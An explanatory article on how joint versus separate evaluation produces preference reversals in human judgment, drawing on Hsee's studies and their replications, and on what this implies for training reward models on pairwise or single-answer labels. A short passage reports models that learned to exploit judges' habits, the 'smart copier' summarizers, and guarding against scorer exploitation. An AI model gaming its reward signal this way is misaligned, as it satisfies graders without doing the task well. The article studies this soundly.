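# Which values a reward model learns when joint and separate judgments diverge

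## How judgments train a reward model, and two ways of asking for them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on judgments by people or other AI systems, then use its scores to train the language model. They can show a labeler two answers side by side and ask which is better, or show a single answer and ask for a rating. Psychologists have known since the early 1990s that people sometimes prefer one option when they see two together, yet rate the other higher when they see each alone. The format of the question can therefore influence which qualities a reward model learns to reward.

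A hiring study shows the effect with few other factors involved. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer for a computer language called KY. Both candidates had computer science degrees from the students' own university. One had written 70 KY programs in the last two years and had a grade average of 3.0 on the university's five-point scale. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. One group saw both candidates, and two other groups saw one candidate each. All three groups answered the same question about what salary they would pay, given a planned range of $20,000 to $40,000.

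In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999), Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues report that students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced one or $32,700 to the one with better grades. Offers to the experienced programmer differed by $6,400 between the two conditions, while offers to the other candidate differed by only $1,500. A student who reads "70 KY programs" with nothing to compare it to has little idea whether 70 is a lot.

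The evidence for this reversal is stronger in the separate judgments than in the joint ones. The gap between the groups that saw one candidate was far too large to put down to chance. The gap among students who saw both was marginal, since a difference that large would turn up about one time in ten even if the students had no real preference. The data firmly support a shift towards experience when students saw the candidates together, which moved the difference in pay by about $7,900. On its own, the side-by-side result fits anything from a lean towards experience to a tie.

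### Evaluation mode and evaluation scale

Judges can see two or more options together and compare them, which is called joint evaluation, or judge one option without seeing the alternatives, which is called separate evaluation. These are the two evaluation modes. A joint–separate reversal occurs when judges favour one option in joint evaluation and the other in separate evaluation.

Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum. In the purest separate evaluation, each person sees a single option and never learns that there was another, as in the hiring study. If the same person judges several options one after another, they can make some comparisons from memory. Much annotation work is probably like this, with annotators rating many single answers in a row, though mostly to different prompts.

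Evaluation scale, as distinct from evaluation mode, is the kind of response the judge has to give, such as a choice, a rating from 1 to 7, or a price. The distinction goes back to Goldstein and Einhorn, who in 1987 called the mode the "response method" and the scale the "worth scale".

Changing the response scale can also change how people rank options. In the classic experiments on gambles, people choose between a likely small win and an unlikely large one, and also state the lowest price at which they would sell each. Their choices and prices often imply different rankings. The standard explanation, as Hsee summarizes it, is that an attribute counts for more when the response is in the same units, so a large dollar payoff affects a price more than a choice. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that the order of preference among gambles also changed between attractiveness ratings and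 buying prices. Theorists disagree about the cause. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* argues that people can have fixed preferences but express them differently on different scales, so a person can choose A over B and still rate B as more attractive. Mellers and colleagues concluded that their data did not fit the 1987 form of that theory, and favoured an account in which the judgment process itself changes with how people are asked.

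This doesn't apply to the hiring study, because every student answered on the same scale, by naming a salary. The reversal must therefore come from whether the options were judged jointly or separately. The original demonstration of a joint–separate reversal, by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White in 1992, lacked that control. Participants picked the more acceptable of two settlements when they saw a pair, but rated acceptability when they saw only one.

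### From labels to scores

A reward model is usually built from a language model. In the standard design, which Lambert describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, engineers add a small output layer that turns the model's representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number. They then train the model on many pairs of answers in which a judge chose one and rejected the other, adjusting it until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. After training, the model can score an answer that nobody has judged, without a second answer to compare it with.

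The meaning of a score depends on the raters who produced the data. According to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), a higher score for one answer to a given prompt implies that those raters would be more likely to prefer it. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer in each pair is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong or both right.

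Developers get labels from several kinds of judge. OpenAI hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Companies also collect votes from users of their products. AI judges, which are language models that rate or compare answers in place of people, can supply more labels than paid staff could.

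The simplest use of the scores is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the top one. Reinforcement learning also changes the language model. Over many rounds, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the language model drifted too far from its original way of writing, partly to keep it producing the kinds of answers for which the reward model's scores were still reliable.

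Both uses search for whatever scores well, so the model can pick up the judges' habits. When Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human judgments to train models to summarize articles, the models became what the researchers call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The researchers suspected that some labelers also looked for copied text as a quick check that a summary was accurate. If the evaluation mode changes what labelers attend to, that change can affect the trained model in the same way.

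### Where common feedback practices fall

Mode and scale can vary independently, which gives four combinations. Developers use all of them.

| | Choice | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint evaluation** | Pick the better of two answers side by side, or the best of four | Score each of two answers shown together |
| **Separate evaluation** | Thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer | Score one answer, for example from 1 to 5 |

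A thumbs-up button belongs in the choice column because the user accepts or rejects an answer, and in the separate row because no other answer to the same prompt is on the screen. The hiring study belongs in the right-hand column because its responses are numbers, in this case salaries, and it covers both the joint and separate rows.

People tend to overlook the top right cell, but it is important for telling the two influences apart. The AI judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, is a current example. The judge reads a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both, and gives each answer its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5. These scores look like ordinary ratings, but they are joint evaluations because the judge reads both answers before scoring either.

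The same judge also gives a score from 1 to 6 for how far one answer beats the other. Graded comparisons like this are common, and they belong in the top left cell with plain choices because the judge is responding to the pair. Anthropic used an eight-point version in its early work on Claude. Lambert notes that developers usually reduce the grades to a record of which answer won before training.

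Practitioners more often describe the options as rankings versus ratings, and Lambert calls this the largest decision in collecting preference data. A ranking usually means a choice among answers shown together, and a rating usually means a score for one answer shown alone. The two are in diagonally opposite cells of the table, so switching between them changes both mode and scale. Suppose a team collects both and finds that rankings favour concise answers while ratings favour thorough ones. The cause could be the presence of the other answer or the switch from picking to scoring. The team could find out which by also collecting scores for answers shown in pairs.

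The finished dataset may not show whether judges compared answers or scored each one separately. One common recipe takes several scored answers to a prompt, labels the top-scoring one "chosen", and pairs it with a lower-scoring one labeled "rejected". These pairs have the same form as data from side-by-side choices, even if judges saw only one answer at a time.

### Why early work preferred comparisons

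The practice of asking for comparisons comes from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on goals that are easy to recognize but hard to write as a formula, such as doing a backflip. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and indicated which was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. A reward model learned from these judgments while the agent trained against its scores and the person kept judging new clips. The backflip took 900 queries and less than an hour of human time.

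The researchers avoided absolute scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. They also tested how the kind of label affects learning. A program reported the true total reward of each clip, and the researchers fitted one reward model to those numbers and another to comparisons. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the numbers were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better. Because no human gave a score, the test is evidence about how easily a neural network fits each kind of label, but not about whether human scores and human comparisons would favour the same behaviour.

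Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models two years later. They too had tried asking for absolute numbers in early experiments, but people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Experiments on synthetic tasks indicated that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. They had labelers pick the best of four texts, since a person who has already read the prompt can judge extra answers with little extra effort. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) later moved from groups of four to pairs, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick describe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023). For InstructGPT, labelers ranked several answers by overall quality.

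Comparisons were also noisy. On the four-way choices, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers on only 38% of sentiment questions and 46% of questions in one summarization task. In the 2020 work on summaries, pairs of labelers agreed 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

These were sensible engineering reasons, but they concern consistency and cost and don't show whether people value the same things when comparing answers as when rating each one alone. A labeler could choose the same answer every time they compared a pair, and give each answer the same rating every time they saw it alone, yet still rate the rejected answer higher.

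### Formats in use in 2025 and 2026

Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on the method that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and treats ratings as secondary. Single-answer feedback is also plentiful, because thumbs up or down is one of the most common ways for live products to collect opinions. Some training algorithms can learn from these labels directly.

"Pairwise" and "pointwise" have two meanings in recent papers. In the sense that matters for the judges' values, developers fit a pairwise reward model to choices between two answers and a pointwise reward model to scores given to single answers. Many engineers instead use the words for how many answers the model reads when it scores. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chat system in production, has a "pointwise" model that reads one answer and a "pairwise" model that reads two, but both learned from the same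 chosen-and-rejected pairs, so both are pairwise in the first sense. The one-answer model guides the reinforcement learning. The developers use both models to compare finished versions of the system, partly to guard against a version that has merely learned to exploit one scorer.

The expense of collecting judgments and the computation needed to use them explain much of this arrangement. Scores for individual answers are more expensive to collect at scale than preferences between pairs, according to *IRPM* (2026), which presents a way to train a one-answer scorer from pairs alone. *CE-RM* (2026) does something similar, using about 29,000 pairs from a public preference dataset that were hard for a small model to judge. During reinforcement learning, however, comparing answers takes more computation than scoring them separately. Sixteen answers to one prompt need 16 separate scores but make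 120 possible pairs. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image generation, cites this extra computation as a reason to train the generator with one-at-a-time scores, while still using pairwise preferences to train the scorer.

Some developers run the comparisons during training despite the extra computation. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), an AI judge compares every pair of answers sampled for a prompt, and the system combines the resulting scores into a reward for each answer. A model that scores one answer at a time, by contrast, only carries over joint judgments that somebody made earlier.

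It is hard to know how common each arrangement is at the largest companies. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

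## Why some qualities are hard to judge in isolation

The usual explanation for joint–separate reversals is the evaluability hypothesis, which Hsee proposed in 1996. Evaluability is how easily a judge can tell whether an attribute's value is good or bad without a comparison. According to the hypothesis, an attribute that is hard to judge alone has little influence in separate evaluation and gains influence when judges can compare options. An attribute that is easy to judge alone gains much less influence from comparison.

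The hiring study fits this account. Hsee asked the students who had seen only one candidate how clear an idea they had of how good each figure was. Their answers averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience on a scale from 1 to 4.

### How a number becomes an impression

Hsee and colleagues begin with two business school applicants who are identical except that one scored 610 on the GMAT, a common admissions test, and the other scored 590. Evaluators care about the score and know that higher is better, so anyone who sees both applicants will prefer the one with 610. If each evaluator sees only one applicant, their judgments depend on what else they know about GMAT scores.

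An evaluator who knows only that higher scores are better cannot tell whether a score of 610 is good. Ratings may vary a lot, but their average should be near the middle of the scale whatever the score, so the curve from score to rating is nearly flat.

An evaluator who knows the average judges scores above it as good and scores below it as bad, so the line becomes a step. If the average is 500, both applicants look good and get similar ratings. If it is 600, one applicant is above average and the other is below, so their ratings differ.

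Someone who knows the best and worst possible scores will rate any two different scores differently. How far apart the ratings are depends on the range. Two applicants whose scores differ by 20 points look further apart when scores run from 550 to 650, where 20 points is a fifth of the range, than when they run from 400 to 800, where it is a twentieth.

Real curves only approximate these shapes. People who know nothing about a test still assume that zero is a bad score, so the flat line tilts slightly. People who know only the average still assume that 700 is better than 601, so the step becomes an S-shaped curve.

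The researchers tested these predictions on 294 students at a large Midwestern university. Each student rated a fictional foreign applicant, Jane, on her potential to succeed in college, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Jane had scored 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400 on an invented exam, depending on the version of the questionnaire. Some students learned nothing about other people's scores, some learned that the average was 1,250, and some learned that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400. About 25 students answered each of the twelve versions. The average ratings were as follows.

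| What students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The best and worst scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without reference information, an extra 300 points raised Jane's rating by only 0.71, and the differences in ratings across the four scores were small enough to be due to chance. The increase may still be real, since students could draw on what they knew about other tests. The groups were too small to show that the curve is exactly flat, but the curve is clearly much flatter than the others.

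As expected, ratings from students who knew the average jumped around that point. They rose by 1.69 between 1,200 and 1,300, the scores on either side of the average, and by less than half a point between the other neighbouring scores. Students who knew the range gave every score a reliably different rating, and their ratings rose by 5.26 across the full 300 points. The rise was again steepest in the middle, which suggests that these students treated the midpoint as a rough average.

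What evaluators know about the exam can also reverse a trade-off. Suppose a rival scored 1,200 to Jane's 1,300 but had better references, which are easy to judge and add one point to a rating. Jane's extra 100 points added only 0.34 when students had no information about the exam, so the rival would win. Among students who knew the range, the same 100 points added 2.54, which would put Jane first. This assumes that the effects of the two qualities simply add up.

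### Turning a reversal off

In a joint–separate reversal, seeing the other option helps judges in much the same way as the range information helped Jane's evaluators. One option is better on an attribute that is hard to judge alone, and the other is better on an easy one. Judges who see a single option give similar marks for the hard attribute whatever its value, so the option that is better on the easy attribute is rated higher. Judges who see both can tell which is better on each attribute, so the hard one also affects their choice. The preference reverses only if the hard attribute matters enough to people, or differs enough between the options, to outweigh the easy one. The hypothesis therefore predicts the direction of any reversal, but not that one will always occur.

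Hsee tested the explanation by changing what people knew. He asked 202 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago how much they would pay for a CD changer. One model held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All the students read that lower distortion means better sound. Some, chosen at random, also read that most models range from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst).

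| What students knew about distortion | Evaluation mode | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less is better | Joint | $228 | $204 |
| Less is better | Separate | $212 | $256 |
| Less is better, and the market range | Joint | $222 | $186 |
| Less is better, and the market range | Separate | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, students who saw only one model offered $44 more for the 20-disc changer, while students who saw both offered $24 more for the one with better sound. With the range, this reversal disappeared, and students offered more for the better-sounding model whether they saw one model ($45 more) or both ($36 more).

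The range information changed the price gap by $89 in separate evaluation, where students saw one model, and by $12 in joint evaluation, where they saw both. Most of the $89 came from the 20-disc changer. Students who saw it on its own offered $256 without the range information and $177 when they could see that 0.01% was close to the worst on the market.

This is the strongest causal evidence for the hypothesis. In most studies of joint–separate reversals, researchers assume that one attribute is harder to judge and interpret the result on that basis. This study randomly assigned which students got the reference information and kept the products and the question the same. The result also counts against the idea that comparison favours whichever attribute people consider more important, because a sentence about the range gives people little reason to care more about sound. The sentence might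 have drawn their attention to sound, but then the joint prices would probably have changed more too.

The study has weaknesses. Hsee tested for a reversal within each information condition but reported no direct test of the difference between them. Without the range, the joint preference for better sound was marginal. The distortion figures were also near the two ends of the market range, where knowing the range is most informative. Even with the range, students felt less able to judge distortion than disc capacity. Their average rating of how clear an idea they had of distortion was 2.53 out of 4 with the range and 1.98 without it, compared with about 3.2 for capacity. This modest gain in knowledge was apparently enough to change the result.

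Explaining only one of two attributes can make joint and separate judgments favour different options where they had agreed before. In a companion study, 98 University of Chicago students priced televisions with ratings for "clarity" and "warranty". The first television scored 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and the second scored 40 and 18. When the students knew only that higher numbers were better, those who saw both televisions offered more for the clearer one, and those who saw only one leaned the same way, though not reliably. The students then learned that the warranty figure was a number of months. Those who saw both still favoured the clearer picture, but those who saw only one now leaned towards the longer warranty. That preference was weak on its own, although the difference between joint and separate judgments was clear.

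A recent replication of the hiring study supports the predicted shift, but not a full reversal. In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, Wong and Feldman (2025) recruited 896 Americans online and updated the salaries to an 11-point scale with steps of $10,000. Participants who saw one candidate gave an average response of 3.89 for the experienced programmer and 4.94 for the one with better grades. Those who saw both gave 4.80 and 4.90, which is a tie. As the hypothesis predicts, seeing the other candidate raised the experienced programmer's pay by almost a full step and barely changed the other's. The gap in separate evaluation was smaller than in the original study, at 0.46 standard deviations against 1.28.

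Hsee acknowledges that reversals may have causes other than differences in evaluability. Judges who compare options may add up the differences between them, while judges who see one option add up the worth of its attributes. If each further gain feels smaller than the last, the difference between two gains shrinks more in separate evaluation than the difference between a gain and a loss. This could reverse a preference even among people who understand every value perfectly. But it doesn't explain why adding a sentence about the range of distortion eliminated a reversal.

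### What makes an attribute hard to judge

An attribute can be precise and still hard to judge if people don't know other values to compare it with. The distortion figures were hard to judge even though they were exact to a thousandth of a percent and students knew whether higher or lower was better. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller in an unfamiliar country who learns that a hotel room costs $50 a night. The traveller knows exactly what $50 is worth, but can't tell whether it is a good price for a room there without knowing other prices.

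An attribute's evaluability depends on who is judging it. An admissions officer who reads GMAT scores every day can judge a 610 on its own, but someone who has never heard of the test cannot. The same experiment can therefore produce a reversal with one group of judges and none with another. Reference information also matters less to people who already have it. Hsee and colleagues cite a 1991 finding by Beattie and Baron that changing the range affected judgments only of unfamiliar things.

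Hsee and Zhang (2010), in *General Evaluability Theory*, extended these ideas into an account of when people respond to differences in something they care about. They identify three influences: evaluation mode, knowledge of the usual values, and whether people have a built-in sense of good and bad for the attribute. People can feel that a room is too cold without knowing the usual temperatures, but most need to know the usual sizes to tell whether a diamond is large. In the CD-changer study, students who knew the range priced each model alone much as others did side by side, which shows that knowledge can partly replace comparison.

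The theory also suggests a way to measure evaluability. *On the Evaluability of Effort*, which applies the theory to judgments of how hard a task feels, treats the difference between joint and separate ratings as a sign of how consistently people can judge a quality. If ratings barely change when a second option appears, people probably already had a usable standard. It could also mean that people were equally unable to judge the quality in both modes, so a researcher would need to check whether the ratings track real differences.

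Comparison can make a quality easier to judge for some options but not others. In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, people considered charitable projects at different distances from their fundraising goals and rated both how needy each project was and how easy that was to evaluate. Comparison made need easier to evaluate for the project closest to its goal, whose average ease rating rose from 4.41 to 4.95, but made no reliable difference for the other two. The need rating of the project closest to its goal also fell, from 5.59 in separate evaluation to 4.70 in joint evaluation, while that of the project farthest away barely changed, from 5.84 to 5.92. People may already assume that a charity asking for money needs it, and revise that assumption only when they see one that needs it more.

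When people lack a standard for judging an attribute, they tend to rely on others that are easier to evaluate. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* defines the resulting error as weighting an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate, instead of by criteria that people would consider more relevant after reflection. This definition assumes that reflection identifies the right weights. That is often reasonable, but a disagreement between joint and separate judgments isn't enough to establish it.

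### Qualities of AI answers

A lecture is perhaps the closest parallel in this literature to a written answer. In the "Dr. Fox" studies of teaching evaluations, students rated polished lecturers who presented little substance above duller ones who covered the material in depth. Marsh, whom Hsee and colleagues quote, suggested in 1984 that students can judge expressiveness and clear speech in isolation because they have heard many other speakers, but have less basis for judging how much content a lecture should cover. He predicted that students' ratings would better reflect differences in content if they compared a lecture rich in content with a thin one. The original studies had not tested this explanation.

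Similarly, a person judging an AI answer will easily notice its tone but may miss what it omits. The table below sorts some common qualities by how easy they are to judge in isolation. Nearly all of it is inference from research on other kinds of judgment. The last column marks the one entry backed by some data on AI answers.

| How judges cope | Quality | What a second answer adds | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
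| Easy to judge alone | Refusal | Little, since the judge can already see that the model declined | Inference |
| Easy to judge alone | Rudeness | Little, since most people have a standard for manners | Inference |
| Easy to judge alone | Broken formatting | Little, since the fault is visible | Inference |
| Hard alone, easier by comparison | Completeness | Points that the first answer left out | Inference, with Marsh's suggestion as a parallel |
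| Hard alone, easier by comparison | Depth | An example of a fuller or shallower explanation | Inference |
| Hard alone, easier by comparison | Concision | Evidence that fewer words could do the job | Inference |
| Hard in both modes | Truth in an unfamiliar field | At most, a sign that the answers disagree | Limited data on hard prompts, otherwise inference |
| Hard in both modes | Hidden bugs in code | Another program that may also have hidden bugs | Inference |
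| Hard in both modes | Long-run effects of advice | Another proposal with unknown results | Inference |

The first group follows the pattern that Hsee and colleagues describe for attributes with only two possible values, such as whether an accountant has a professional licence. A judge who sees one value knows at once whether it is the better one. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that attributes people judge easily in isolation are often qualitative, while those that need a comparison are almost always quantitative. A judge can easily tell whether an answer is a refusal, but whether the model was right to refuse can be very hard to judge, both separately and jointly.

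Completeness is hard to judge in isolation because a judge seldom knows in advance how much an answer could have covered. An answer that lists four side effects of a drug may look thorough until the judge sees another that lists seven. Completeness would be easier to judge for a pharmacist who already knows the full list, or for a labeler who has rated hundreds of answers and has some idea of what a thorough one looks like, though mostly from other prompts.

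The hypothesis applies less well to concision. The argument about test scores depends on judges knowing which direction is better, but the shortest answer isn't always best. Judges who see two answers side by side can easily tell which is shorter, but not necessarily which length is right. The comparison helps most when both answers convey the same things, because the extra words in the longer one are then clearly unnecessary.

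Even for these qualities, a second answer can be a poor reference point. A list of seven side effects looks complete next to a list of four, though both may omit the most dangerous one. Students in the CD-changer study could use the market range to compare each model with most others on sale, but a judge given a second answer sees only one alternative, often from the same language model and with the same gaps.

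The third group involves a different problem. A quality is hard to evaluate when the judge can see its value but doesn't know how good that value is, like the student looking at a distortion of 0.01%. It is hard to verify when the judge knows what would be good but can't tell whether the answer has it. For example, a labeler reading a claim about an obscure tax law wants it to be true but may have no idea whether it is. The evaluability hypothesis concerns the first problem, because it assumes the judge can see the value. Comparison can give the student a reference point, but it doesn't give the labeler the facts needed to check the claim.

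*Vibe-Eval* (2024), which describes a test set for language models that can also interpret images, gives some evidence of how hard such judgments can be. The researchers found answers to their hard prompts particularly difficult to rate. A group of expert raters scored every model very harshly, and the scores were close to random. This is weak support for the last group in the table because the researchers wanted hard prompts that the leading models of the time could not solve, so the raters may have been right to give low scores. The result also doesn't show whether seeing answers side by side would have helped.

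A second answer can sometimes alert a labeler to something that needs checking. If two answers give different dates for the same treaty, at least one is wrong, and a careful labeler might look up the date. If one answer includes an input that makes the other's program crash, the labeler can run it and find the bug. That input would help just as much in a note attached to a single answer. The facts needed to judge advice about changing careers or treating a chronic illness may not exist yet when the labeler has to choose.

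Judges who cannot verify a quality may turn to a stand-in, such as the number of sources an answer cites. Hsee and colleagues distinguish this kind of substitution from evaluability. Cholesterol is an indirect measure of health, and it can be easier or harder to judge than health itself, depending on whether a person knows what the readings mean. Similarly, a labeler may not know whether six citations is a lot for a given question, but can easily see that six is more than two. Comparing answers therefore makes the count easier to judge and may give it more weight, even though the labeler still does not know whether any of the sources support the claim.

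## Reversals in judgments of goods, quantities and public causes

Researchers have found similar reversals in other studies where, as in the hiring and CD-changer studies, each option was better in one respect and worse in another. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which students priced used music dictionaries. One had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one that looked new, while those who saw both offered more for the larger one. In a 1993 study by Lowenthal, people who compared two congressional candidates voted for one who would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanor conviction over one who would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People who judged one candidate at a time rated the candidate with the clean record higher, although the response scale changed along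 with the evaluation mode.

It is hard to call either preference in a trade-off a mistake. Other studies offer people two options, one plainly better than the other, or vary only a quantity, or add something to an already good option.

### A better option that loses on its own

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 69 students to imagine buying ice cream on a beach by Lake Michigan. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and the other piled 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. The students saw a drawing of one or both servings and wrote down the most they would pay. In a second version, 98 students saw life-size drawings without measurements, and the larger serving exactly filled its cup.

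Another 104 students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale at a store where sets usually cost $30 to $60. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all in good condition. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. It had 31 usable pieces in total.

| Study | Evaluation mode | Larger option | Smaller option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, with measurements | Separate | $1.66 | $2.26 |
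| Ice cream, with measurements | Joint | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream, drawings only | Separate | $1.80 | $2.23 |
| Ice cream, drawings only | Joint | $2.02 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware | Separate | $23.25 | $32.69 |
| Dinnerware | Joint | $32.03 | $29.70 |

In all three studies, students offered reliably more for the smaller option when each saw only one option, and reliably more for the larger one when they saw both. As in the hiring study, the response scale was the same in both modes. Hsee argues that students who saw one option judged the amount against the size of the cup or the total number of pieces. Seven ounces looks generous in a small cup, and 31 good pieces out of 40 looks like a damaged set. Students who saw both options could compare the amounts directly, so the quantity of ice cream and the number of intact pieces counted for more.

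Seeing both options together affected valuations differently in the two settings. In the first ice cream study, most of the change came from the overfilled cup, whose valuation fell by 70 cents when students could also see a larger serving. With dinnerware, most of the change came from the larger set, whose valuation rose by almost $9. Comparison reduced the influence of the cup's attractive presentation and the larger set's visible fault.

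Hsee points out that none of the students who saw a single option knowingly chose less over more, because only the experimenter knew about both options. He expects the effect to be weaker among people who sell ice cream, since they know what 7 ounces is worth without looking at the cup, and also weaker if both servings are overfilled.

*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first ice cream study and the dinnerware study with 403 participants and a preregistered analysis plan. The table gives each effect size in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the replication.

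| Study | Evaluation mode | Direction of the original effect | Original size | Replication size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | Separate | Smaller serving priced higher | 0.74 | 0.32 (0.07 to 0.56) |
| Ice cream | Joint | Larger serving priced higher | 0.92 | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) |
| Dinnerware | Separate | Smaller set priced higher | 0.97 | 0.76 (0.50 to 1.02) |
| Dinnerware | Joint | Larger set priced higher | 0.37 | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) |

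The ice cream reversal is real but less than half as large as it first appeared. People who saw only one dinnerware set clearly valued the smaller set more, but people who saw both were close to indifferent. The replication of the hiring study had the same outcome.

In the dinnerware replication, the surprising result, that people value the larger set less when they judge it alone, held up better than the obvious one, that they prefer it when they see both sets. Seen together, the sets came out tied. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk on the replication, raises the possibility that the proposed mechanism is wrong. If people undervalue the larger set only because they can't tell how good 31 pieces is, they should prefer it once they can count both sets. But some buyers may see the nine broken pieces as rubbish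 to throw away, or wonder how the store treated the rest. They wouldn't consider the larger set better in every way, so a tie makes sense. The tie is more of a problem for the idea that comparison leads people to the better option than for the idea that it changes what they attend to, because people's relative preference still moved a long way towards the larger set when they saw both.

An invented example shows the same structure in AI answers. A user asks how to lower a heating bill. One answer promises ten tips but stops after eight good ones. The other promises five and gives six, all of which are among the eight. A labeler who sees only the first answer may mark it down as incomplete, and one who sees only the second may be pleased by the extra tip. A labeler who sees both can tell that the first has more useful advice.

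### Judging an option against its own category

People who judge something in isolation can also take a reference point from memory. According to Kahneman and Miller's 1986 norm theory, they tend to think of other things of the same kind and compare it with those. A good example of a modest category can then look better than a poor example of an impressive one.

Hsee demonstrated this with gifts. He asked 83 students to imagine that a friend had given them a goodbye present before they went to study abroad. Some read about a $45 wool scarf from a store where scarves cost $5 to $50. Others read about a $55 wool coat from a store where coats cost $50 to $500. Although the coat cost $10 more, students rated the friend who gave the scarf as more generous, with an average of 5.63 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 5.00 for the coat.

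This is the best replicated result on these effects. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the study with 7,646 participants in *Many Labs 2*, a project that retested 28 psychology findings in many countries. They adjusted the prices for inflation and converted them to local currencies where necessary. Participants again rated the friend as more generous for giving the scarf, with an average of 5.50 compared with 4.61. The difference was 0.78 standard deviations, slightly larger than the original 0.69. Vonasch and colleagues found a difference of 0.99. Not every finding in *Many Labs 2* replicated. The effect in a 2001 study of emotion and risk by Rottenstreich and Hsee went from 0.74 to a tiny one in the opposite direction.

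Neither the original gift study nor the version in *Many Labs 2* had a group that saw both gifts, so the large sample shows that category affects separate evaluations but doesn't show a reversal. Whether the students made a mistake is also debatable. Hsee argues that people should judge a giver's generosity only by the cost of the gift. But a recipient might reasonably think that a friend who bought nearly the best scarf in the store was trying harder to please than one who bought nearly the cheapest coat.

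Studies of public causes did include both joint and separate judgments. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade asked people about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, among the elderly, and about cyanide fishing in coral reefs around Asia. When each person saw only one problem, cyanide fishing was rated higher, both for importance and for the satisfaction people expected from contributing to a solution. People who saw both problems rated the cancer higher on both questions. In an earlier study, Kahneman and Ritov found the same pattern in how much people would contribute. When each person saw only one headline, people would give more to protect Australian mammals that hunters had nearly wiped out than to address skin cancer among farm workers. People who saw both headlines would give more to address the cancer.

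Hsee and colleagues attribute both results to how people categorize the problems. Multiple myeloma seems minor next to the health problems that come to mind most easily, while cyanide fishing seems serious for an environmental problem. When people see the two together, they can compare them directly instead of judging each within its own category, and most apparently think a human illness matters more than damage to a reef. Joint judgment therefore gives more weight to a problem's overall importance.

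Irwin, Slovic and colleagues reported a more lopsided reversal in 1993. When people chose between better air quality in Denver and a video recorder, they overwhelmingly chose the air quality. When people priced each one separately, most would pay more for the video recorder. Category may partly explain this, but the study is harder to interpret than the others because people chose in one condition and named prices in the other. Hsee and colleagues also suggest that a direct choice could make it feel selfish to put a small luxury ahead of everyone in Denver. People who price clean air in isolation may think only about what it is worth to them.

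### When quantity barely matters

In 1992, Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay each year to save migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. Different groups read that the plan would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average payment by 10%, so the implied value of each bird fell from 4 cents to about 0.04 cents.

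The result resembles the nearly flat line for Jane's exam scores, since few people know how many birds die in oil ponds. The respondents may also have named an amount that felt right for a bird charity, in which case knowing more about bird deaths would not have made much difference.

This result is a tie in separate evaluation, not a reversal, and Desvousges and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare the three plans. Hsee and colleagues predict that the number would matter more if people compared them. They cite a 1998 study by Frederick and Fischhoff, which found that people responded much more to scale when each person valued several goods of different sizes. Some of that increase could come from people guessing that the researchers expected their answers to change with the numbers.

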